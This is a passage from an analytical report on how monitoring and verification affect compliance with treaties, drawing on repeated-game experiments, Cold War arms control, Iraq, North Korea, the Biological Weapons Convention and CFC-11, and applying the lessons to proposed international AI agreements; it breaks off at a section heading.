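These results fit the theoretical point that a response has to be likely as well as harsh. They fit less well with Ambrus and Greiner's 2012 experiment, in which harsher punishment greatly raised contributions. Players played 50 rounds with the same two people and could learn from experience what a fine cost.

### The benefit of the doubt

A faulty record does less harm if people don't react to every bad entry. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) studied how readily people react to such entries. In the experiment, 206 students in New York played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Some saw exactly what their partner had done. The others saw a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, showing cooperation as defection or the reverse. In the public version, both players saw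 both signals. In the private version, each player saw only the signal about their partner, and so did not know what the partner had seen.

| | Accurate information | Public signals with errors | Private signals with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds of the last four games | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing the partner defect or a signal of it | 41% | 55% | 47% |
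| Estimated share of players using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

A lenient strategy here is one that does not always punish a single bad signal. The estimates suggest that people used such strategies more when signals could be wrong, though the increase was not statistically significant for private signals. A separate test, on players who had cooperated throughout, found significantly more leniency when signals could be wrong, whether they were public or private. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues concluded that these changes in strategy reduce the damage from errors.

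Leniency makes sense here. Suppose a player is 90% sure that her partner always cooperates, and thinks that otherwise he always defects. One bad signal lowers her confidence to 50%, and a second in a row lowers it to 10%. Waiting for the second signal avoids a lot of needless retaliation. It also gives a real cheat an extra round, which does little harm in this game but could do serious harm where a short breach is enough to win.

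Surprisingly, cooperation was significantly higher with public signals than with accurate information. Other experiments have produced conflicting results, so it would be rash to conclude that errors help cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette, for example, found in earlier work that cooperation fell as public signals became noisier.

The version with private signals most resembles the situation of two rival intelligence services. People in it cooperated about as often as people with accurate information, although in theory private errors make cooperation harder. The cooperation rate was 58% with public signals and 46% with private ones, but this difference was not statistically significant either. These results suggest that a shared record matters less than the theory implies.

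That may be because cooperating in this game brought a large benefit for a small sacrifice. A player gave up 8 points and the partner gained 30.4, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. In the experiments reported in *Private Monitoring Revisited*, players cooperated more with public than with private signals only when the benefit of cooperating was low relative to the sacrifice. A shared record may therefore be most useful where restraint requires a large sacrifice and brings only a modest gain.

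### From students to states

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that usually occur together. A treaty that introduces inspections often also brings new diplomatic contacts and new penalties, and governments sign it when relations are already improving. In the laboratory, the experimenter can charge a penny for a report and change nothing else. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that a small reporting fee can leave a record empty, and that people sometimes punish each other on poor evidence until the losses cancel the gains from cooperation.

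These experiments are weak evidence about how large such effects would be between states. Camera and Casari's participants earned about $17 each for two hours, at 2.5 cents a point, so a seller who gave and got nothing back lost 15 cents. Nobody could lose so much in one round that later rounds no longer mattered. A government worried that a rival will get superintelligence first faces that danger, and it might refuse a risk that a student would readily take. It might also check the evidence far more carefully before accusing anyone.

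A student in these experiments decides alone and can learn from dozens of rounds in an afternoon, whereas a government decides through ministries and agencies that may want different things, and it may face a serious breach only once. The United States and China also know who they are dealing with and can talk. Camera and Casari report that in similar experiments, revealing identities raised cooperation by 20 percentage points and letting groups of four chat raised it by 40. Their discouraging result with anonymous strangers may therefore apply more to a large market of AI developers and chip buyers than to two governments.

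The experiments also used records that nobody could forge. Errors occurred at random, and players in the experiments with faulty records knew how often to expect them, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would try to bias the errors in its favour. Having a record did not reveal anything dangerous about a player, so these experiments cannot test Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why states refuse inspection. To test it, an experimenter would have to let players use what they learned from the record to attack each other, and let them choose whether to be watched.

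## Arms-control and environmental cases: what monitoring did to behaviour

Governments, unlike the students in these experiments, have had to decide whether to admit inspectors who might use what they saw against them. Six cases between 1958 and 2019 show what governments decided and what followed. Other things changed alongside the monitoring in every case, so each outcome has at least one other possible explanation.

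### SALT I and the INF Treaty

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing the number of their long-range nuclear missiles but failed to agree. Eight years later they signed SALT I, which included a similar freeze. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without entering the country.

According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, much research went into ways to verify limits without access to the other side's territory. The agreement relied on "national technical means", a country's own satellites and other remote sensors. This still required some cooperation. In Article V, which the National Academies reprint, each government promised not to interfere with the other's sensors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic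 Arms Limitation Talks* notes that they also promised not to deliberately hide things from those sensors.

Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so SALT I limited launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union then shifted their competition from launchers to warheads, and went on fitting several to each missile.

The rival explanation for SALT I is parity. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles and a freeze would have kept it there, but by 1972 it had caught up. Cost also mattered. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Johnson warned the Soviet premier that both countries were about to spend colossal sums without becoming much safer. By 1972 satellites, parity and expense all favoured an agreement, so this case cannot show how much each contributed.

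The INF Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which were small and sat on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

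In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors also used radiation detectors. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the banned SS-20 looked just like the permitted SS-25 from outside, but their warheads emitted different neutron patterns.

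The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. American and Soviet teams carried out more than 230 on-site inspections in the first year, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They accepted this partly because each side had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed very little.

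Coe and Vaynman's own evidence partly supports crediting the treaty to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, rather than to better inspection procedures. They report that the Soviet leadership came to see the military's objections to inspection as a cover for bureaucratic waste and incompetence, and an earlier leadership might not have reached that conclusion. But Ronald Reagan was president in both rounds, so a new leader cannot explain why the Americans retreated from inspections anywhere at any time. Perhaps the Americans had never seriously meant their offer to ban the missiles altogether. Perkovich says that Reagan's official Richard Perle promoted the idea as a way to win support in Congress for new weapons, and that Gorbachev's acceptance came as a surprise.

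Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The State Department reported a Russian violation in every compliance report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The United States had detected the breach, knew who was responsible and responded, but its response freed both countries from the limit. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987, in which case ending the treaty did little to punish it.

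An earlier violation ended better. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile-defence treaty signed alongside SALT I did not allow one. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. Nobody could hide or move the building, and by then Gorbachev wanted further agreements more than the radar.

### The test-ban talks: three inspections or seven

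Nuclear explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Underground explosions mainly produce seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, point out that the experts left open how to decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

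The next five years of negotiation were largely about that question. The United States at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the tremors that seismologists could not identify. It later lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, after which the Soviets believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

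Neither three nor seven inspections would have been likely to catch a lone secret test. The original American figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If inspectors had chosen tremors at random, three inspections would have had a 3% chance of catching one secret test, and seven a 7% chance. For a series of five tests, the chances of catching at least one would have been 14% and 31%, compared with 68% for the original 20 inspections. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and the Kennedy administration thought eight to ten inspections would be enough to deter cheating. Even so, the choice between three and seven was political, like the disputes Daley expects over AI monitoring.

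The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also had a reason to refuse inspections that was unrelated to secret tests. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Britain had objected to inspections between the world wars on similar grounds. Coe and Vaynman quote the First Lord of the Admiralty, who feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". That discovery might have led France to doubt that Britain could defend it.

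On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which required no inspectors, and finished it in ten days. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, record that Kennedy won the US military's support by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The superpowers stopped testing in the open air, which greatly reduced fallout, but continued underground for about three more decades.

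The real obstacle to a full ban may have been that military leaders and weapons laboratories in both countries wanted to keep testing, rather than the limits of seismology. A treaty that permitted underground tests let them continue. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces another theory, from the American envoy Averell Harriman, that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China with a treaty that most of the world would sign and China would not. That would explain why he signed in 1963, but not why he left out underground tests. The difficulty of verifying a ban on those tests does explain the omission, and it also gave opponents on both sides a respectable reason to object.

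### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check that it did. Iraq first hid much of what it had. Inspectors learned the full extent of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family dispute. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspections.

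Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because inspections would also have exposed Saddam's personal security. The presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. Inspectors needed to interview staff of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam from assassination. The United States was meanwhile encouraging coups, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime.

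From outside, this looked just like cheating. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq still had active programmes, relying almost entirely on presumption. They reasoned that a government so good at concealment would leave little evidence, so finding nothing could not count in Iraq's favour.

Coe and Vaynman reject the view, held by many investigators after the war, that Saddam resisted inspections to keep Iran guessing. The pattern of obstruction supports them, since bluffing Iran would not have required him to keep inspectors out of his bedrooms in particular. They are less convincing when they argue that full access would have prevented the war. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, made several hundred visits in less than four months and found no stockpiles, and the United States invaded anyway. Iraq's cooperation was still incomplete, so this is an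 imperfect test. But a government that wants to remove a rival may not be looking for reassurance, and better records would have given Saddam little protection against such a government.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea let inspectors in, and they found that it had made a false declaration. In May 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990. It declared about 90 grams, and a bomb takes several kilograms.

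The inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloth and sent the dust to laboratories. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste it had supposedly come from. North Korea had therefore handled more plutonium than it admitted, though the samples could not show how much more.

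In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two North Korean sites that appeared in American satellite photographs and probably held undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended its withdrawal. The IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of its past nuclear activity.

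The evidence against North Korea was about as clear as monitoring is likely to produce, but it did not bring restraint. The Security Council passed a resolution urging North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, partly because China was reluctant. The United States considered bombing the reactor site, but North Korean artillery could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul. A deal in October 1994 finally stopped plutonium production. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until the deal collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

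One reading is that North Korea decided to get nuclear weapons after it lost Soviet protection, and that the inspectors could not have changed that. The eight-year freeze is some evidence against this, although North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium during it. The inspectors' discovery probably helped bring about the bargain by making the problem impossible to ignore. The other causes were the payment and the threat of war.

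### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and within about two years began a major expansion of its secret weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

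Outsiders had a good clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the matter, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, since anthrax does occur in livestock, and no outsider could visit the plant. An outside team was unable to map where the victims had been until 1992, after the Soviet collapse, when it found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist from the programme, had defected to Britain, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the programme existed.

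The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention partly because nobody was checking. The negotiators could leave out verification in part because the United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use, so it saw little to lose if others cheated. Some Soviet scientists also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said he believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991. American openness might therefore have weakened the case for the Soviet programme, though its leaders had other motives.

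Inspections would also have been difficult because, as Daley points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. When governments tried to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Disputes over defensive research and export controls also held it back, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Even a right to inspect might not have been enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but that none had ever taken place.

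### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink every year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, to about 67,000 tonnes. Changes in air circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it, because the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown,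 and simulations reproduced that growth only when emissions rose. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to arrive together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. They concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 again.

Measurements from two stations closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, narrowed the search. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) combined these measurements with weather models to trace where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The measurements could not show where the rest came from or identify a factory, but investigators on the ground could identify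 factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the campaign group's own 2018 investigation, which found widespread illegal use of the gas by Chinese foam makers.

China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019.

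This is the most encouraging of the six cases, but some of the decline may have come before anyone had accused China. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell in eastern China a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. The first public report appeared in May 2018. Foam makers may also have found a cheap legal substitute, which would have made it much easier to give up CFC-11 regardless of inspections. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* documents an increase in a replacement gas that developing countries may still use until 2030. Exposure probably sped up a change already under way and made it harder to reverse.

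The response did not stop every related emission. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11 but also has other industrial uses. Foam made during the violation will keep leaking CFC-11 for years.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Detection | Attribution | Response to a breach | Security cost of monitoring |
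|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Satellites | Clear | Soviet Union dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar | Low |
| INF Treaty | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence | Clear, though Russia denied it | United States withdrew | High, until negotiators narrowed the inspections |
| Test ban | Easy in the air, doubtful underground | Usually clear | None needed, as underground tests stayed legal | High for the Soviet Union |
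| Iraq | Inspectors and a defector | Clear | Sanctions, air strikes and invasion | Very high for the regime |
| North Korea | Dust samples and satellites | Clear | A resolution, then a bargain | High at military sites |
| Biological weapons | An accident and defectors | Doubtful until 1992 | Private pressure | High, for companies as well as states |
| CFC-11 | Air samples | Region clear, factories not | Chinese enforcement | Almost none |

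Violations were easiest to attribute in the arms-control cases. A missile on Russian territory belongs to Russia, and a government can't easily blame somebody else for its own reactor. Attribution was harder in the CFC-11 case because private companies broke the rule while their government claimed to be enforcing it.

Responses to violations failed more often than detection did. Violators backed down over the Krasnoyarsk radar and CFC-11, where they had little to lose. North Korea and Russia cared much more about their weapons, and proof of their violations did not change their behaviour. The Montreal Protocol would probably have been harder to enforce if CFC-11 had been essential to China's army.

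Detection was often slow. The Soviet biological programme ran for well over a decade before outsiders had proof, and scientists reported the CFC-11 violation more than five years after it began. The North Korean discovery came about three years after the first undeclared separation. All three discoveries took longer than even the 12 months that Gan's main example allows at the start of an AI pause.

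### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like missile silos and battleships, large data centres are expensive, hard to move and slow to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects the largest ones to be straightforward to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to control advanced chips the way governments control fissile material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker's view that preparation could reduce the problems to "levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control".

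The INF sensor is an especially useful precedent because it revealed one fact about each missile and hid the rest, which is what Daley wants from a filter on computing records. But the sensor's task was simpler. Fujimoto and Benz stress that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against an agreed standard, whereas no existing instrument shows whether an AI system will prove harmful. An agreement that only counts computing operations avoids this difficulty but shares the weakness of SALT I, which counted launchers while the number of warheads grew.

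Chips are also harder to count than missiles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Destroying a missile removes it for good, but dismantling a data centre does not remove a model that its developer has already copied abroad.

AI also changes faster than diplomats have usually worked. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and the two rounds of INF talks spanned seven. At the slowest of the rates in *The Closing Window*, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold during talks as long as SALT I and about 2,000-fold during talks as long as INF. A threshold that made sense when talks began would be useless by the time the treaty was signed, unless the negotiators had agreed on a way to revise it.

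Fujimoto and Benz list two further differences, from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. One is that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI. The biological protocol and CFC-11 are better guides here than the missile treaties, because companies may lobby against inspection to protect trade secrets and may break rules that their own government means to keep. The other is that AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. This is less persuasive while the most capable models still need very large data centres.

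The hardest difference to overcome between missiles and AI is how much a successful cheat might gain. The INF negotiators could tolerate some hidden missiles because neither superpower could have used them to escape the other's retaliation. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable, and that there may be no such basis for agreement in a race towards a lasting AI monopoly. A monitoring system as good as the one for INF would be too weak if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, but the experience of the Cold War is much more relevant if leads turn out to be small and temporary, as they mostly were with missiles.

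## Comparisons across treaties: does stronger verification go with better compliance?

Six cases are too few to isolate the effect of monitoring, but comparing many agreements might do better. Researchers now have good data on what treaties let inspectors do, but much weaker evidence on whether stronger verification makes states comply.

### Which treaties have strong verification

*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. About 60 arms control professionals and students spent two days analysing it in April 2026. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), sorted 128 agreements by the oversight they provide and found that nearly 40% provide none. Governments made 17 agreements with verified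 compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

A second team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, combined six variables to score the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100 (*Trust but Quantify*, September 2026).

| Variable | Weight |
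|---|---|
| Number of verification mechanisms | 2.0 |
| Depth of access for inspectors | 2.0 |
| Whether inspections are automatic, or the inspected state can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Number of phases of a weapon's life that the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Whether the inspectors are independent of the parties | Lower |
| Provisions on satellites and other national technical means | Lower |

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. New START scored 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82.

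Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher for verification on average than treaties on low-risk ones, so governments tend to demand more checking of more dangerous weapons. There are large exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons scored low even though the weapons are very dangerous, while the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly over each other's territory, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these cases better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict inspections because they had the same incentive and ability to do so. That explanation does not fit the Iran deal, in which one country accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

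The score measures the design of verification, not its effect. It came out of a two-day exercise. The team chose the weights, and users of its online tool can change them to produce a different ranking. A high score is also weak evidence of later compliance. The INF Treaty ranks third, but Russia broke it after the inspections had ended.

Other teams used the database to study who does the inspecting. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among more states, an international body inspects in 47% of cases. International bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla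 and colleagues found that international bodies run only 21% of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections.

The two teams draw different lessons for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate that inspects automatically when monitors detect unusual computing activity, because states rarely demand an inspection of a country with a powerful patron. Chennery and colleagues would have governments start with bilateral oversight of laboratories and build an international body later. The data can't show which approach is better because they record what negotiators usually chose, not what worked best.

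### Why high compliance may prove little

If researchers matched these design scores with a list of violations, the result could still mislead them, because states know what they intend to do when they choose which treaties to sign and how much inspection to accept.

In a hypothetical case, 100 states sign a treaty banning a weapon, with optional inspections. Fifty have no interest in the weapon and never build it. The other fifty want it, and 25 of them build it secretly. Inspections don't affect any state's behaviour, but states with nothing to hide accept them more readily.

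| | Accept inspections | Refuse inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested states | 40, of which 0 cheat | 10, of which 0 cheat |
| Interested states | 10, of which 5 cheat | 40, of which 20 cheat |
| All states | 5 of 50 cheat (10%) | 20 of 50 cheat (40%) |

In this table, inspections appear to cut cheating by three quarters, although they have no effect. Among the states that wanted the weapon, half cheat in each column. But a researcher can make that comparison only by knowing which states wanted the weapon.

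A simple comparison across treaties could also make strong verification look worse than it is, if governments demand more checking where cheating is more tempting or more dangerous. Suppose inspections halve cheating among interested states, from 50% to 25%. This time other governments insist on inspections mainly where they are suspicious, so inspectors visit 40 of the interested states and 10 of the uninterested ones. Ten of the 50 inspected states cheat, compared with five of the 50 others, so inspections seem to double cheating even though they halved it among interested states.

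Inspections also expose more cheating. If 20 states cheat and outsiders notice a fifth of them, the public record shows four violations. If inspections reduce the number of cheating states to 10 but expose 90% of them, the record shows nine.

The best-known version of the selection argument is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though almost nobody punishes violations. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, limited resources or social and economic change, and recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

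Downs and colleagues compared judging treaties by their compliance rates to judging school orchestras by how many mistakes they make. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it plays easier pieces. States may likewise comply because they sign easy treaties. Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

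Deeper treaties, which require larger changes in policy, need heavier punishments to deter cheating. In one example, two countries have tariffs of 100% and value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

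The SALT agreements were shallow by this standard. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and SALT II allowed 50–70% more nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty and START I went much deeper without strong enforcement provisions, which counts against the theory. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what would have happened without those treaties. The reply is reasonable, but the theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty.

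The two camps also disagree about transparency. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, of the managerial school, argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating regardless of the prospect of sanctions, because it lowers the expected benefit of a violation. Downs and colleagues argue that transparency matters almost entirely because of how other states react to what it reveals. They cite the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The United States failed to detect most Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew of or suspected. Chayes and Chayes are right when each state prefers to comply as long as the others do (an assurance game), but Downs and colleagues are right when each state gains by cheating whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

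### Correcting for selection: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Sceptics think the treaty merely attracts countries that never wanted the bomb. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq all tried to cheat as members. So at least some members wanted the bomb, though this does not show how many others the treaty held back.

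Statistical studies disagree too. Six of 13 found that NPT membership went with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. So few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of programmes can change a study's conclusion. It is also hard to tell why a country joined. One government may have had no interest in the bomb, another may have given up its plans under pressure from allies, and a third may have inherited a commitment it regrets.

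In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection. Each observation was one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about a sixth as high.

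Matching is only as reliable as researchers' measurements of what governments want. Suppose that in the invented example, where inspections do nothing, researchers classified each state correctly 80% of the time. Among the states they classed as interested, 25% of those that accepted inspections would cheat, compared with 47% of those that refused. Better information makes the apparent effect of inspections smaller but doesn't remove it.

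Countries that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate probably contains some error of this kind. Their tests suggest that unmeasured factors would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result. Membership therefore probably reduces proliferation, but the true effect could be well below the sixfold difference.

The estimate also covers the effect of membership as a whole. Members accept inspections, but they also receive help with civilian nuclear technology and face more pressure if they seek the bomb. To isolate the effect of inspections, researchers would have to compare similar members under weaker and stronger inspection rules.

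The rules became stronger after 1991, when the Gulf War exposed an Iraqi bomb programme that inspectors had missed. The IAEA then committed itself to checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved an optional Additional Protocol with stricter inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems, which are IAEA inspections under that protocol, the INF and START inspections, and the sensor network for nuclear tests. Weaker predecessors had missed some serious violations. This is good evidence that stronger systems detect more, but there were only a few known attempts to evade them, and a violation that everybody missed would not be in the data. The comparison also doesn't show how many governments were deterred from trying.

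A treaty's compliance record may influence even members that nobody suspects of cheating. Kaplow (2014) argued that states use the record to predict how well a treaty will work, especially when what they gain from it depends on whether others comply. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) develops this argument for the NPT. In this account, states become more likely to comply as years pass with few violations, and more likely to cheat if cheating is widespread. Tests on data about members' nuclear programmes support this, as does the history of Japan's deliberations about the bomb. However, selection might explain part of the pattern. If the most determined states cheat early, the rest will look more compliant over time even if they ignore the record.

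### Oversight without enforcement

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises their broader analysis of 224 quantitative studies, which covers treaties on trade, finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The others worked better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no measurable difference.

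This fits the view of Downs and colleagues that a response matters more than information. It is weaker evidence about arms inspections, because the analysis excluded bilateral treaties, including those between Washington and Moscow, which have the highest verification scores. The analysis also pools very different kinds of oversight. A committee that reads governments' reports on human rights has little in common with a team that counts warheads.

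Selection affects these results as well. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, expecting few consequences for violations. Such a treaty could appear to worsen abuses because of who joined it.

### Good relations and broken treaties

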